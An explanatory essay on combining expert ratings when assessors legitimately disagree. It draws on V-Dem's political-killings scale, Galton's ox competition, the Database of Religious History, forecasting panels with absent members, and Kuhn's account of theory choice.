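# Crowdsourcing expert ratings when assessors legitimately disagree

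## What it means to rate something by asking many experts

Expert rating is a way to measure things that nobody can count or weigh directly. A project asks several people who know a subject to grade, classify or estimate some feature of it, then has to decide what to do with their answers, which often differ. Political scientists use this method to compare countries, historians of religion use it to compare ancient cults, and forecasters use it to estimate the probability of future events. One of the largest such efforts is Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden.

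The question is whether a country had freedom from political killings in a given year. By a political killing V-Dem means one that the state or its agents carry out, without due process of law, to get rid of a political opponent. The agents include police, prison officers and paramilitary groups. Experts choose one of five grades, and Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*, give the full wording, which comes down to this:

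| Grade | Freedom from killings is | Political killings are | Top leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | fully respected | non-existent | (does not arise) |
| 3 | mostly respected | a few isolated cases | do not incite or approve them |
| 2 | somewhat respected | occasional | typically do not incite or approve them |
| 1 | weakly respected | frequent | do not actively work to prevent them |
| 0 | not respected | systematic | typically incite and approve them |

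Many states that kill their opponents work hard to hide it, so experts can't look up the answer and have to go by signs, such as the disappearance of opposition members. Experts notice different signs and weigh them differently, so V-Dem wants at least five experts for each country and year, each working alone. For the March 2026 release, it recruited an average of 5.1 experts for each combination of a country and a themed set of questions, according to *V-Dem Methodology v16* (Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues, 2026).

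The experts disagree even about familiar countries. For the United States between 1900 and 2012, the average grade mostly lies between 3 and 4, with the widest disagreement in the first half of the twentieth century. The experts were also split on the Netherlands between 1960 and 2012, although Pemstein and colleagues remark that most scholars would say political killings there were isolated or non-existent in that period. The experts were unanimous that the country was free of such killings only for 2013 and 2014, and by then some of the original experts had dropped out, so fewer were left to disagree. Estimates for Cambodia often range across three grades. But agreement is easiest to get at the ends of the scale, where the evidence is overwhelming. All the experts gave the lowest grade to Cambodia for the years of the genocide and to Germany during the Holocaust.

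Some of the trouble in the middle comes from the scale itself. Each grade below 4 combines how common the killings are with how involved the leaders are. These usually go together, but suppose a president personally orders two murders in a year and there are no others. The country would get a 3 based on frequency but something closer to a 0 based on the president's involvement. The scale has no rule for this case, so two careful experts with the same information could give very different ratings.

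V-Dem feeds the political-killings rating into its liberal democracy index, and international evaluations use V-Dem's data in ways that can affect a country's standing.

An *assessor* is a person who gives a rating, whether the project invited them or they volunteered. (V-Dem's documents call this person a "country expert", "rater" or "coder".) An *item* is the thing the assessor rates, for instance Cambodia in 1965. A *property* is the feature of the item that the question is about, here freedom from political killings. One item can have many properties, and V-Dem's dataset has 531 separate indicators of democracy. A *rating* is one assessor's answer about one property of one item. It can be a grade, a category, a number or a probability.

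An *aggregate* combines several assessors' ratings of the same item. It can be a single number, such as the mean, or a distribution, such as "three fifths of the assessors chose 4 and two fifths chose 3". An *answer key* is a set of known correct answers for checking ratings. The political-killings question has no answer key, unlike a school examination, and this is the main reason it is hard to say which assessors are good at it or which aggregate is best.

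### Three kinds of target

Whether an answer key could ever exist depends on what the assessors are trying to hit.

Sometimes the target is a fact that will come out in due course. The classic example is an ox. At a livestock show in Plymouth, visitors paid sixpence each to guess what a particular ox would weigh once a butcher had slaughtered and dressed it. The statistician Francis Galton borrowed the cards afterwards and found 787 that he could use. As Galton (1907), in *Vox Populi*, reported, the middlemost guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight 1,198. Forecasting questions have the same structure, and so does the question of whether a published finding will replicate, provided that somebody actually runs the replication. The assessors commit themselves, the world delivers the answer, and everyone can see who was close. (If the ratings are probabilities it takes more than one answer.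 An event that someone called 70 per cent likely may fail to happen without that person having been wrong, so one has to look at many forecasts together.)

Even this simple answer key was miscopied. Wallis (2014), in *Revisiting Francis Galton's Forecasting Competition*, checked Galton's worksheets and found that the ox had weighed 1,197 pounds and that the median guess was 1,208. Galton had miscopied the weight and then, apparently to make the subtraction work, changed the wrong number. He repeated both errors in his memoirs a year later. With the correct figures, the median guess was 11 pounds too high and the mean guess, 1,197 pounds, was exactly right. Two reasonable aggregates of the same ratings therefore gave different answers, and the ox's measured weight made it possible to tell which was closer. One ox is too little evidence to conclude that means are generally more accurate than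 medians.

Other targets are facts that we may never learn. The priests of some ancient cult either taught that the dead are punished for what they did in life or didn't (or some did and others didn't), but the people who knew are dead and most of what they wrote is lost. An assessor can have good grounds for an answer, and a new inscription might turn up, but no project can plan on it. V-Dem has a milder form of this problem. It extends its ratings back to 1789 for about 91 countries, and for the years before 1900 it generally relies on one assessor per country, since so few people know enough about, say, the politics of a small state in 1830. The absence of disagreement when there is only one assessor doesn't make a rating certain, so Pemstein and colleagues attach much more uncertainty to these early estimates.

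Other properties, such as the quality of a research paper or how democratic a country is, depend partly on where one draws the boundaries of a concept. Coppedge and colleagues say there is no consensus on what democracy means beyond a vague notion of rule by the people. They find seven principles of democracy in the literature, including electoral, liberal, participatory and egalitarian principles, and V-Dem publishes separate indices for five of the seven.

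A country's rating can depend heavily on how the concept being rated is defined. V-Dem's electoral democracy index has five components, each running from 0 to 1: elected officials, clean elections, freedom of association, freedom of expression and the share of people who may vote. A country where only half of the people may vote could still score a perfect 1 on the other four.

- If every component is a necessary condition, one should multiply them, and the country scores 0.5.
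- If strength in one component can make up for weakness in another, one should take a weighted average. Suffrage has a weight of one eighth, so the country scores about 0.94.
- V-Dem takes the midpoint between these two results, which is about 0.72.

All three numbers describe the same imaginary country, and none rests on a factual mistake, so more facts would not settle how democratic it really is. Coppedge and colleagues see merit in both multiplying and averaging. Multiplying reflects the fact that the right to vote is worth little if the elections are fraudulent. But people without a vote are still better off if they can organise, strike and read an independent press, as in Switzerland before 1971, than if they can do none of this, as in Mussolini's Italy, and averaging captures that difference. In practice the choice has little effect on countries' relative positions, since the official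 index correlates at 0.94 to 0.99 with the alternatives they tried. It mainly changes the general level of the scores.

Assessors can disagree about such properties without being wrong, but only within the room for interpretation that the concept leaves. An assessor who gave Germany a 4 on political killings for 1943 would be wrong on any reading of the question.

Most real questions mix fact and judgment. How many people the police killed in a certain year, and on whose orders, is a fact, though perhaps one that will never be known. Where "somewhat respected" ends and "mostly respected" begins is a judgment. V-Dem's procedures reflect this difference fairly well. Its staff collect data for factual indicators from existing sources, while outside assessors rate the evaluative ones. For several of the factual indicators, two teams of research assistants gathered the same data independently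 and looked for the error when their entries did not match. When assessors disagree on an evaluative indicator, there is often no error to find, so V-Dem keeps all the ratings and uses a statistical model to combine them and estimate how uncertain the result is.

### Where the practice comes from

Histories of the subject usually begin with Galton's ox, which James Surowiecki made famous in *The Wisdom of Crowds* (2004). The RAND Corporation, an American research institute that advised the US Air Force, later asked experts a question with no known answer. In 1951, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*, RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to damage the United States beyond repair. One expert thought 167 would be enough, and another gave a figure more than twice as high. Dalkey and Helmer (1963),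 in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, described RAND's technique, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires and receive feedback on one another's opinions between rounds. Roger Cooke's "classical model", which he set out at length in 1991, instead weights experts by how well they answer questions from their own field with known answers, as *Expert Elicitation* explains. The web then made it possible to consult experts on a much larger scale. V-Dem's assessors log in to an online survey, and the project has recruited more than 5,000 of them, in recent years partly through open calls on the internet and social media.

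Galton's ox competition prompted an argument in 1907 that still recurs, about whether the crowd he had measured was made up of experts. Galton had taken the competition as evidence about popular judgment, and compared the average competitor to the average voter. F. H. Perry-Coste, a reader of *Nature* in Cornwall, objected. Such competitions were very popular there, and he suspected that the great majority of entrants were butchers, farmers and other cattle men, who judged the meat on live animals as part of their job. He knew of a butcher's son, not yet thirteen, who was one of the best judges in the district. He concluded that Galton had measured the judgment of experts. Galton replied in *Ballot Box* (1907) that he thought many competitors were amateurs, because there were too many of them to be mostly experts, some of the guesses were wild, and people like to bet on things they know little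 about. But he admitted that he had no facts to test this with, so although the crowd's estimate was good, nobody knew how many of its members were experts. He suggested that future cards include a line for the competitor's occupation.

### Five assessors and four items

In an invented example of the problem of combining ratings, a platform asks five competent assessors to grade four countries, A to D, on the political-killings scale. Each assessor grades all four without seeing the other assessors' answers.

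| Item | Assessor 1 | Assessor 2 | Assessor 3 | Assessor 4 | Assessor 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Assessors 1, 2 and 3 always agree with one another, and so do assessors 4 and 5. On A, B and D, assessors 4 and 5 are exactly one grade below the other three. Someone who saw only those rows would probably guess that these two are strict markers who see much the same situation as their colleagues but require more for a high grade.

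They rated C three grades lower. If strictness were the only reason, they should have given C a 3, as they did with A. Perhaps they know something the others missed, or were misled by a bad source. Or perhaps C is like the country with the murderous president, where the answer depends on which half of the wording an assessor gives more weight to. We can't tell from the ratings alone which explanation is right.

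The odd gap on C stands out only because the same five people also rated A, B and D. Most of V-Dem's assessors rate a single country, and a project in that position might have only the row for C, with three 4s and two 1s.

The platform still has to decide what to publish for C. It could side with the majority and publish a 4, which means that political killings do not exist there, even though two competent assessors think they are frequent. It could publish a middle figure such as 3, which means a few isolated cases, though none of the five assessors described C that way. It could also publish both answers side by side and let readers interpret them, or withhold the rating until assessors 4 and 5 have explained their answers.

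## Open platforms and the experts who choose to take part

Every assessor in that example graded all four countries. That would be unlikely on an open website. Someone who knows country C might grade only that one, someone else might grade only A and B, and the people who know most about D may never have heard of the site.

*Self-selection* means that assessors decide for themselves whether to take part and which items to rate. The two choices cause different problems. When experts choose whether to join, those who do may differ from experts in general, for example by being younger or having more free time. When they choose their items, some items may get several ratings and others none. A project can allow either choice without the other. It could accept every qualified volunteer and then assign the items, or hand-pick its experts and let them choose what to rate. Visitors to the Plymouth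 livestock show chose only whether to take part, since there was just one ox to guess about.

Organisers also have to decide who counts as an expert, who checks the work, how many ratings each item needs, whether assessors may see earlier ratings, and what assessors get in return. The first two decisions are much easier if the correct answers will be known later. The ox competition could let anyone guess for sixpence, because the butcher's scales would show whose guess was good. Metaculus, a forecasting website, lets anyone open an account and forecast whichever questions they like, and scores them once the outcome is known. The Social Science Prediction Platform, which collects forecasts of research results before they are out, has the same advantage. The organisers of a database about ancient religion will have no such answers to check ratings against, so they have to judge people before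 they contribute, usually by their credentials.

### The Database of Religious History

The Database of Religious History (DRH) is a free online database at the University of British Columbia. It began in 2012 as part of a research project on how religion and morality evolve. Its founders wanted to test hypotheses, such as the idea that large societies arose together with belief in gods who watch and punish people. They needed historians' knowledge in a form that a computer could count, but historians were not eager to provide it. Slingerland, Monroe and Muthukrishna (2023), in *The Database of Religious History (DRH)*, recall that one of them collected the first two entries in person, on paper, and that one of the two scholars agreed to contribute only in exchange for New York State Riesling.

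Scholars can now volunteer through the website by filling in a form and choosing the editor whose field is closest to theirs. The editor decides whether to approve them. As a rule of thumb, an expert should be at least an advanced graduate student in a relevant university department. Editors can make exceptions, for instance for people who had no chance of getting academic credentials, according to *On the Category of Religion* (Monroe, Spicer and colleagues, 2023). Gino Canlas, one of the editors, mentions indigenous elders, members of religious communities and archaeologists who work for local administrations in Peopling the Past's *Interview with Gino Canlas of the Database of Religious History*.

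An approved expert can start an entry immediately. Each entry describes a religious group, place or text, with a range of dates and an area on a map. The editor helps define the entry, reviews the finished version and publishes it with a DOI, a permanent identifier that other scholars can cite. Canlas describes the gatekeeping as light. Editors try to make sure that contributors understand each question, but they don't overrule an answer just because they disagree with it. They do sometimes object to a whole entry. Edward Slingerland, the director, told RSN, the American Academy of Religion's news magazine, around 2017 that the editors had found at least one entry below standard and published it after a radical rewrite.

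Most of the questions are of the form "Is a supreme high god present?" or "Is a spirit-body distinction present?", and there are four possible answers:

- Yes
- No
- Field Doesn't Know
- I Don't Know

Early versions offered only Yes and No. Later versions added "Field Doesn't Know", which means the evidence doesn't settle the matter for anyone, and "I Don't Know", which describes only the respondent's own knowledge. Slingerland and colleagues report that many more people finished their entries once they had these options, and they expect a cluster of "Field Doesn't Know" answers to show where research is needed. The options should also prevent some spurious disagreement. If two scholars have no idea whether a cult believed in punishment after death, and the form makes them choose between Yes and No, they may well give opposite answers.

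Contributors can also restrict an answer to elites, religious specialists or the general population, or give it narrower dates than the rest of the entry. So a scholar thinking of monks and one thinking of villagers can each specify which group they mean. Answering No to a question hides its follow-ups, but filling in an entry is still a lot of work. Some entries answer more than 400 questions, according to cIRcle, the university library's online repository.

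In the interview with RSN, Slingerland said that "experts hate" the tick boxes, because humanities scholars train for years to complicate categories. Every question therefore has a comment box. At first the DRH encouraged people to click an answer and move on. This was quick, but contributors were dissatisfied and analysts got answers without explanations. The DRH's guidelines now ask for a comment explaining each answer, and contributors can attach sources to individual answers. At the time of the interview, citations were optional, and Slingerland said the expert was ultimately the authority for the claims in an entry.

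Contributors can also read one another's entries. V-Dem's experts each work alone, but the DRH had by then introduced a function that let an expert affirm, challenge or comment on any answer in someone else's entry, with the whole history visible. This is a good way to find out where scholars disagree, but it is less good for counting how many agree, since someone who clicks "affirm" has already seen the first answer and may be deferring to it.

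The DRH had 1,000 entries and 488 expert contributors on 24 February 2023. By that November, Monroe and colleagues reported more than 1,200 entries and 550 contributors. Volunteer experts wrote three quarters of the 937 entries that existed in late December 2022. Research assistants or students wrote the rest from published scholarship or other databases, and the expert sometimes checked the result.

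In return, contributors get a citable publication and a fee. Slingerland and colleagues hope the fee will become unnecessary once hiring and promotion committees give credit for a DRH entry, but they concede that the humanities have little agreement on what digital publications are worth. Slingerland complained to RSN that his colleagues would still rather write for a printed volume that takes eight years to appear, costs $250 and has about twelve readers. The fee was still offered in January 2026, when the Center for Critical Research on Religion's *Call to contribute to a new grant on new religions* (2026) invited 200 scholars to fill in a new questionnaire for the DRH. The organisers expected an entry to take about 14 hours and paid 300 Canadian dollars per entry, or roughly 21 dollars an hour.

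### Five entries for Paul

A search for "Paul" in the DRH returns five entries about the early followers of Jesus who were associated with the apostle Paul. Scholars traditionally call this movement "Pauline Christianity". Some now avoid the name, because nobody at the time had a concept of Christianity and these people were followers of a Jewish prophet. The entries differ in their names, maps and dates, and in how they describe the movement's beliefs and practices. On Wikipedia, whoever edited the article last would decide which of these opinions to mention. The DRH keeps all five and lets analysts decide how to weight or filter them. MediaCommons' *Quantifying Religion* describes each answer as fallible and as "the answer of a single scholar".

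This records disagreement honestly but makes it hard to measure. It isn't clear whether the DRH has five ratings of one item here or one rating each of five items. Suppose one scholar answers that the group believed in punishment after death and another answers that it did not. They may read Paul's letters differently, or they may agree about the letters and disagree about which communities to include. Before computing any aggregate, an analyst has to decide which entries describe the same group, and the scholars themselves disagree about that.

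Joseph Watts and colleagues raised a broader version of this problem in a 2021 paper on building databases from ethnographic records. The DRH's entries for religious groups include the Central African Iron Age, which covers a vast area and a very long period, and the Oneida Community, a single commune in nineteenth-century New York. Watts and colleagues argued that such differences in scale make systematic comparison difficult. They also objected to the separate questionnaires for groups, places and texts, because the questions are not all the same.

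Slingerland and colleagues reply that analysts can exclude entries above a certain size. They describe the very broad entries as placeholders, mostly taken from other reference works, which narrower entries will supplement or replace. Editors now tell contributors that "smaller is better". A contributor writing about Buddhism under the Tang dynasty, for example, should pick one sect in one place over a fairly short time, and an analyst interested in Tang Buddhism as a whole can combine the small entries. The database also links corresponding questions across the three questionnaires, so a search for special treatment of corpses finds groups that practised it, places where it happened and texts that prescribe it.

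They concede that someone who cared only about statistical analysis would not have designed the DRH this way. It began with only religious groups. Archaeologists complained that they could describe a temple but say little about who had worshipped there, and textual scholars had the same trouble with the readers of their texts. Forcing these experts to invent a group would have driven many of them away.

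The reply works well for extreme cases, since one filter removes the Central African Iron Age, but less well for the remaining entries, because every contributor has drawn the boundaries in their own way. Linking the questions doesn't make the answers equivalent either, since a text can prescribe a burial rite that nobody ever performed. Slingerland and colleagues accept that analysts will have to construct their own samples and units, and call one such attempt "not easy". The DRH has therefore made contributing easier but analysis harder. This seems reasonable, since the project would have no data without its volunteers.

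### Research assistants instead of volunteers

Seshat: Global History Databank is the main alternative. Its organisers choose a set of regions around the world, identify the states or other political units that ruled each one, and divide their history into slices of 50 to several hundred years. Paid research assistants fill in the same variables for each slice. The organisers decide what gets done next, and they can train everyone to read the questions the same way. But they have to pay wages, and the assistants often work outside their own fields.

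Slingerland and colleagues compared the two databases on the Middle Yellow River Valley in China. One of Seshat's variables is whether people believed that the afterlife enforces morality. Seshat also publishes short narratives about the religious history of each region, and the codes and the narratives don't fit together well:

| Period | Dates (CE) | Seshat's code | Seshat's narrative, as Slingerland and colleagues report it |
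|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern Han | 25–219 | absent | Buddhism brought in the idea of punishment after death, but was not an official ideology |
| Western Jin | 265–317 | absent | Mahayana Buddhism was an official ideology |
| Northern Wei | 386–557 | present | no explanation for the change |
| Sui | 581–617 | present | no explanation for the change |

The first "absent" makes sense if the code refers only to official ideology, as Slingerland and colleagues suggest it might. The second "absent" doesn't make sense, because Mahayana Buddhism teaches that the dead face the consequences of their actions. The DRH's entries for the same region and centuries contain both Yes and No answers, even within each of Daoism, Confucianism and Buddhism.

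The people making this comparison run the DRH, the rival database, and chose the example themselves, so it can't show how often Seshat has such problems. But in a valley where Buddhists, Daoists and Confucians lived side by side, "present" and "absent" are both defensible, and a reader who sees only a single code for the period can't tell that there was a choice to make. Seshat does have better coverage, with sixteen codes on religion and ideology for each of these periods, because its organisers assigned the work. The DRH has an entry on a sect only if someone volunteered to write one or the team recruited an author.

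### Who turns up, and what they write about

Self-selection is attractive because people tend to choose subjects they know. Bennett, Benjamin and colleagues tested this in *Making a Wiser Crowd* (2018) by letting people choose which questions to answer. The combined answers of people who volunteered for a question were more accurate than those of people who had to answer it. But these questions had known answers. On a contested question about religion, people may volunteer because they know a lot or because they want to promote a particular view, and it is harder to tell which.

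The drawbacks are clearest in coverage. In the notes to its January 2026 data release, *Standard Cross-Cultural Sample of Religion* (2026), the Database of Religious History team describes the data as "heavily overweighted" in certain regions and periods, and leaves it to analysts to correct for this. Slingerland and colleagues had admitted in 2023 that coverage largely reflected the expertise of the founding director and the early postdoctoral researchers. Slingerland, the founding director, studies early China, and the database's first two entries came from scholars of early Chinese religion.

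This affects any analysis that counts entries. Poulsen and DeDeo (2023), in *Inferring Cultural Landscapes with the Inverse Ising Model*, used the DRH to study which religious beliefs and practices tend to occur together. They started from 838 records and did not correct for uneven sampling by time or place, which is reasonable for what they present as a preliminary demonstration of a method. But a combination of beliefs that is common in such data may be common among religions in general, or only among the religions that DRH contributors like to study. Analysts can give less weight to regions with too many entries, but weighting cannot make up for regions with none.

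The membership is skewed too. Canlas said in March 2023 that many of the experts came from North America and Western Europe, though a large number came from elsewhere. Monroe and colleagues argue, probably correctly, that letting scholars nominate themselves reduces the influence of elite networks, which often decide who gets to write for a handbook. But they report that people also join because an editor recruits at their university or a colleague tells them about the project, so personal connections still matter.

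Another skew, harder to see, comes from who is willing to quantify their knowledge. Slingerland and colleagues write that humanities scholars are typically opposed in principle to turning their knowledge into numbers. If so, the scholars who join are unusual in being willing to click Yes or No at all. They might also be readier than others to see a "supreme high god" in a tradition that has no such term, but this can't be checked, because the scholars who refused to take part left no answers to compare with.

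The DRH has tried to remedy this by organising some of the recruitment itself. By 2023 it employed six postdoctoral researchers, each of whom was to plan the "minimum" and "ideal" coverage of their own area and then fill the gaps by persuading colleagues to write entries or by writing them themselves. The project behind the 2026 call goes further. In *Mapping Modern Faith and Human Flourishing*, Newcombe and Christopher plan to add 400 contemporary religious movements. Inform, an organisation at King's College London, is to arrange half of the entries, and Christopher is to commission the other half, mainly from scholars and trained insiders in Asia and Africa. The call is for entries by scholars, by current members or leaders, and by critics or former members, so it deliberately varies the assessor's relationship to the group, which an ordinary open call would leave to chance.

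### Why a simple average jumps

Self-selection causes another problem when a project repeats its questions. Suppose nothing changes in country C from one year to the next, and no assessor changes their mind. In the first year all five answer, giving three 4s and two 1s, for an average of 2.8. In the second year assessors 4 and 5, who gave the 1s, are too busy to answer, and the average rises to 4.0. A reader of the published series could conclude that political killings had stopped.

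The European Central Bank runs a quarterly Survey of Professional Forecasters, in which forecasters estimate the likelihood of different inflation rates. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, found that more than 130 forecasters had taken part since the survey began, but more than half had not done so regularly. Many stopped responding for long stretches, and some later returned. The absences do not look random. Forecasters who answered more often tended to make smaller errors, and the panel was often least stable in turbulent times, when people most wanted its forecasts.

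For their tests, Johnson and colleagues took the 16 forecasters with the most complete records, over 99 quarters. Not one of the 16 had answered every time. They used the first 42 quarters to set up the various methods and the remaining 57 to compare them. The table gives the typical size of each method's error in forecasting inflation a year ahead, where 1.00 is the error of a simple average of whoever answered:

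| Method | Relative error |
|---|---|
| Average of whoever answered | 1.00 |
| Reuse each absent forecaster's last forecast | 1.03 |
| Fill each gap with that forecaster's own average | 1.05 |
| Give more weight to forecasters with smaller past errors | 1.13 |
| Johnson and colleagues' model | 0.92 to 0.93 |

The obvious fixes all made things worse. Reusing a forecaster's old forecast brings in outdated information, especially if the forecaster has been away for two years, and weights based on past errors become unreliable when the participants keep changing.

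Johnson and colleagues' model works out what an absent forecaster would probably have said from what the others are saying now. A simplified version needs only two forecasters with equal weight. One usually predicts 2 per cent and the other 3 per cent, so the average is 2.5. If the second skips a quarter, the simple average falls to 2.0, although nobody has become more optimistic about inflation. Now suppose that whenever the first forecaster has gone up by one point in the past, the second has gone up by 0.8 points. If the first forecaster's current prediction is *x*, the best guess for the absent one is 3 + 0.8(*x* − 2), and averaging the two gives

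combined forecast = 0.9*x* + 0.7.

If the first forecaster still says 2 per cent, the result is 2.5, as before. If the first forecaster goes up to 2.5, the result is 2.95. The remaining forecaster's weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.9 because the two usually move together, so the one who stayed takes over most of the absent colleague's influence. If their forecasts had been unrelated, the weight would have stayed at 0.5 and the absent forecaster's usual forecast of 3 per cent would have gone into the constant. The full model does this for all 16 forecasters at once. It also widens the range of uncertainty when someone is missing, because a guess at their forecast is less reliable than the forecast itself.

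This second feature seems to matter more than the first. The average error fell by only about 8 per cent, but the model was much better at assigning probability to the inflation rates that occurred. The evidence comes largely from one episode, since most of the improvement came during the COVID-19 period and the surge in inflation that followed. In the middle of the sample, the model at times did worse than the simple average. Johnson and colleagues also ran the analysis on the survey's unemployment forecasts as a check.

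Their method needs a record of the same people answering the same questions many times, which the DRH lacks. In early 2023 it had about two entries per contributor, usually on different subjects, so there is little basis for predicting what an absent scholar would have said about somebody else's sect. Even a good record can mislead. On countries A, B and D, assessors 4 and 5 were always one grade below the other three. If they had skipped country C, a model that relied on this pattern would have predicted a 3 from each of them, for an average of 3.6 across all five assessors, but both actually gave it a 1.

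## What makes a disagreement between assessors legitimate

The ratings alone don't show why assessors 4 and 5 gave country C a 1. Their ratings are worth keeping if they had a good reason and worth correcting if they made a mistake.

A disagreement is *legitimate* if the ratings could reasonably still differ when no assessor has made a mistake. A mistake is something an assessor could have avoided with ordinary care and competence, such as clicking the wrong box, ignoring the wording of the question, overlooking an obvious source or drawing a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. An assessor can be wrong without making a mistake in this sense. For example, the guess that the Plymouth ox would weigh 1,150 pounds was wrong, but a careful butcher could have made it.

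When the target is a fact, both sides of a legitimate disagreement can therefore be reasonable, but at most one of them is right.

Some writers use "legitimate" more narrowly. Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018), in *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, cite Luciana Garbayo's distinction between legitimate disagreement, in which experts interpret the same evidence differently, and verbal disagreement, in which they misunderstand each other's terms. Two assessors who agree about every killing in a country and understand each other, but disagree about whether four a year counts as "a few", don't clearly fit either category.

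### Six reasons why ratings differ

The simplest reason assessors disagree is that one of them made a mistake. Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, paid crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search topic and to copy out the sentences that supported each judgment. For the topic "Find quotes from Sun Tzu", one worker copied out a suitable quote but rated the page "Definitely Not Relevant".

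Assessors may also have different evidence. For example, one may read the local newspapers while another relies on foreign correspondents. Neither has been careless, but they may agree as soon as they share what they have read.

Assessors may also read the question or the item differently. Another of the search topics asked for folk remedies for a sore throat, and the official judge seems to have decided that home remedies and herbal remedies were not folk remedies. Welsh (2012), in *Expertise and the Wisdom of Crowds*, suspected something similar in reviews of shows at the 2011 Adelaide Fringe, an arts festival in Australia. Amateurs averaged 4.33 stars out of 5 and professionals 3.55, and their ratings of the 191 shows both groups reviewed correlated at only 0.32. Professionals may have been rating artistic merit while amateurs rated their own enjoyment. But the amateurs had also chosen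 which shows to see, and people usually choose shows they expect to like, so we can't tell from the averages alone which explanation is right.

Different thresholds are easiest to see when assessors cite the same evidence. For the topic "How do you identify a Norway Spruce?", four workers in Kutlu and colleagues' study copied the same few sentences about the tree's height, trunk and shoots from a page. Two called the page definitely relevant, one probably relevant and one probably not relevant, so they disagreed about whether the same information was enough.

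Different weights matter when a property has several parts, such as how common political killings are and how involved the leaders are.

Finally, assessors may have different values. Two people rating how free a country is could agree on what its laws prohibit and how the courts apply them, and still disagree about whether a ban on hate speech makes the country less free.

Which of these count as legitimate depends on the target:

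| Why the ratings differ | If the target is a fact | If it depends on a concept's boundaries |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | never | never |
| Different evidence | yes, until they share it | yes, until they share it |
| Question or item read differently | yes, if the wording allows both readings | yes, if the wording allows both readings |
| Different thresholds | only if the form demands a grade, or a Yes or No | yes, within the wording |
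| Different weights | disputed | yes, within the wording |
| Different values | only through the threshold | yes, if the property is partly a matter of value |

Whether a disagreement about a fact is legitimate does not depend on whether anyone will learn who was right, as they will with the weight of an ox but may never with the teachings of a lost cult.

Thresholds and values can affect how assessors answer even a factual question. Suppose two historians both think it 70 per cent likely that a cult taught punishment after death. If a form accepts only Yes or No, each must decide whether 70 per cent is enough for a Yes. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists can't avoid such decisions, and that how much evidence is enough depends on how bad a wrong answer would be, which is a value judgment. John Norton, a philosopher of science, replies in *Epistemic Virtues* that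 Rudner showed only that scientists make ethical judgments as members of society, which few people doubt. A project can mostly avoid the issue by asking for a probability, since both historians would then answer 70 per cent.

### Two reviewers who weigh novelty and rigour differently

Two reviewers mark three papers out of 10 for novelty and for rigour, and their marks match exactly. But one gives novelty 70 per cent of the weight and the other gives it 30 per cent.

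| Paper | Novelty | Rigour | Score with 70% on novelty | Score with 30% on novelty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 9 | 4 | 7.5 | 5.5 |
| Q | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |
| R | 4 | 3 | 3.7 | 3.3 |

The reviewers disagree about whether paper P or paper Q is better, and no further fact about either paper would settle it. The journal could settle it by announcing how to weight the criteria, and from then on a reviewer who used a different weighting would be making a mistake.

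The best-known defence of such disagreements comes from Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, in an essay published in 1977. In outline, Kuhn, in *Objectivity, Value Judgment, and Theory Choice*, argues as follows:

1. Scientists share certain criteria for a good theory. It should be accurate, consistent, broad in scope, simple and fruitful.
2. The criteria are imprecise, and they often favour different theories.
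3. Nothing that scientists share fixes how to apply the criteria or how much weight each one gets.
4. Someone who applies the shared criteria with a defensible weighting is not being irrational.
5. So two scientists with the same evidence can choose different theories without either being irrational.

In one of Kuhn's examples, the oxygen theory of combustion explained the weights of substances before and after a reaction, which the phlogiston theory had hardly attempted. But the phlogiston theory explained why metals resemble one another much more than their ores do, which the oxygen theory didn't. A chemist who wanted the more accurate theory had to decide which of these it was more important to get right. Another example comes from astronomy. Copernicus's theory was simpler than Ptolemy's in that it needed one circle per planet, rather than two, to explain the broad pattern of the planets'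 movements. But calculating where a planet would be on a given date took about as much work with either theory.

Okasha (2011), in *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, points out that an ambiguous criterion can always be split into clearer ones. "Simplicity", for example, becomes "few circles" and "easy sums". The deeper difficulty is how to weigh these against each other. Okasha adds that if one theory beats another on every criterion, no acceptable weighting can favour the worse one. Journal editors can use this as a test. If paper R is worse than paper P on both novelty and rigour, a reviewer who prefers R has either made a mistake or is using a criterion that nobody mentioned.

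Okasha then raises the possibility that no rule for combining the criteria is acceptable, whereas Kuhn thought there were many. He treats each criterion as a voter who ranks the theories. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that with three or more options, no voting rule can meet four modest conditions at once. The rule must handle any set of rankings, respect a unanimous preference, give no single voter the power to overrule everyone else, and compare two options without regard to how the voters rank a third. If the same holds for theories, there would be no defensible weightings, which would undermine premise 4. The escape Okasha finds most promising, from the economist Amartya Sen, is to use more information than rankings. The two reviewers do this, since their marks record how much better one paper is than another. But they also have to assume that a point of novelty and a point of rigour are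 comparable, which is not obvious.

In the University of Pittsburgh's *HPS 2501/Phil 2600 Philosophy of Science Fall 2011* (2011), Norton makes a more basic objection, that Kuhn never explains why these criteria should lead anyone to the truth. Members of a crazy cult with an elaborate doctrine also share values, find them vague, have to trade them off and argue about them at length, so by Kuhn's account their choices of doctrine are as rational as a chemist's choices of theory. Norton thinks the connection to truth is easy to explain for consistency and accuracy, but much harder for simplicity.

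This seems right for factual targets. Two historians who weigh the same sources differently have a legitimate disagreement only if each weighting is relevant to finding out what happened. A historian who trusts whichever source is most favorable to his own church does not meet this condition, however openly he argues for doing so. The objection is weaker in the reviewers' case, because a journal may want novelty for its own sake.

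Kuhn also thought that science needs this kind of disagreement. The University of Washington's *Models Discussion* quotes his argument that a new theory gets a proper test only if some people work on it while others stay with its rival, and that a shared algorithm would prevent this. Copernicus's system was no more accurate than Ptolemy's until Kepler revised it, more than sixty years after Copernicus's death, and Kepler might never have done so if accuracy had been all that counted. However, people can work on a theory without believing it, so Kuhn's argument is a good reason for scientists to pursue different projects but a weaker reason for them to report different ratings.

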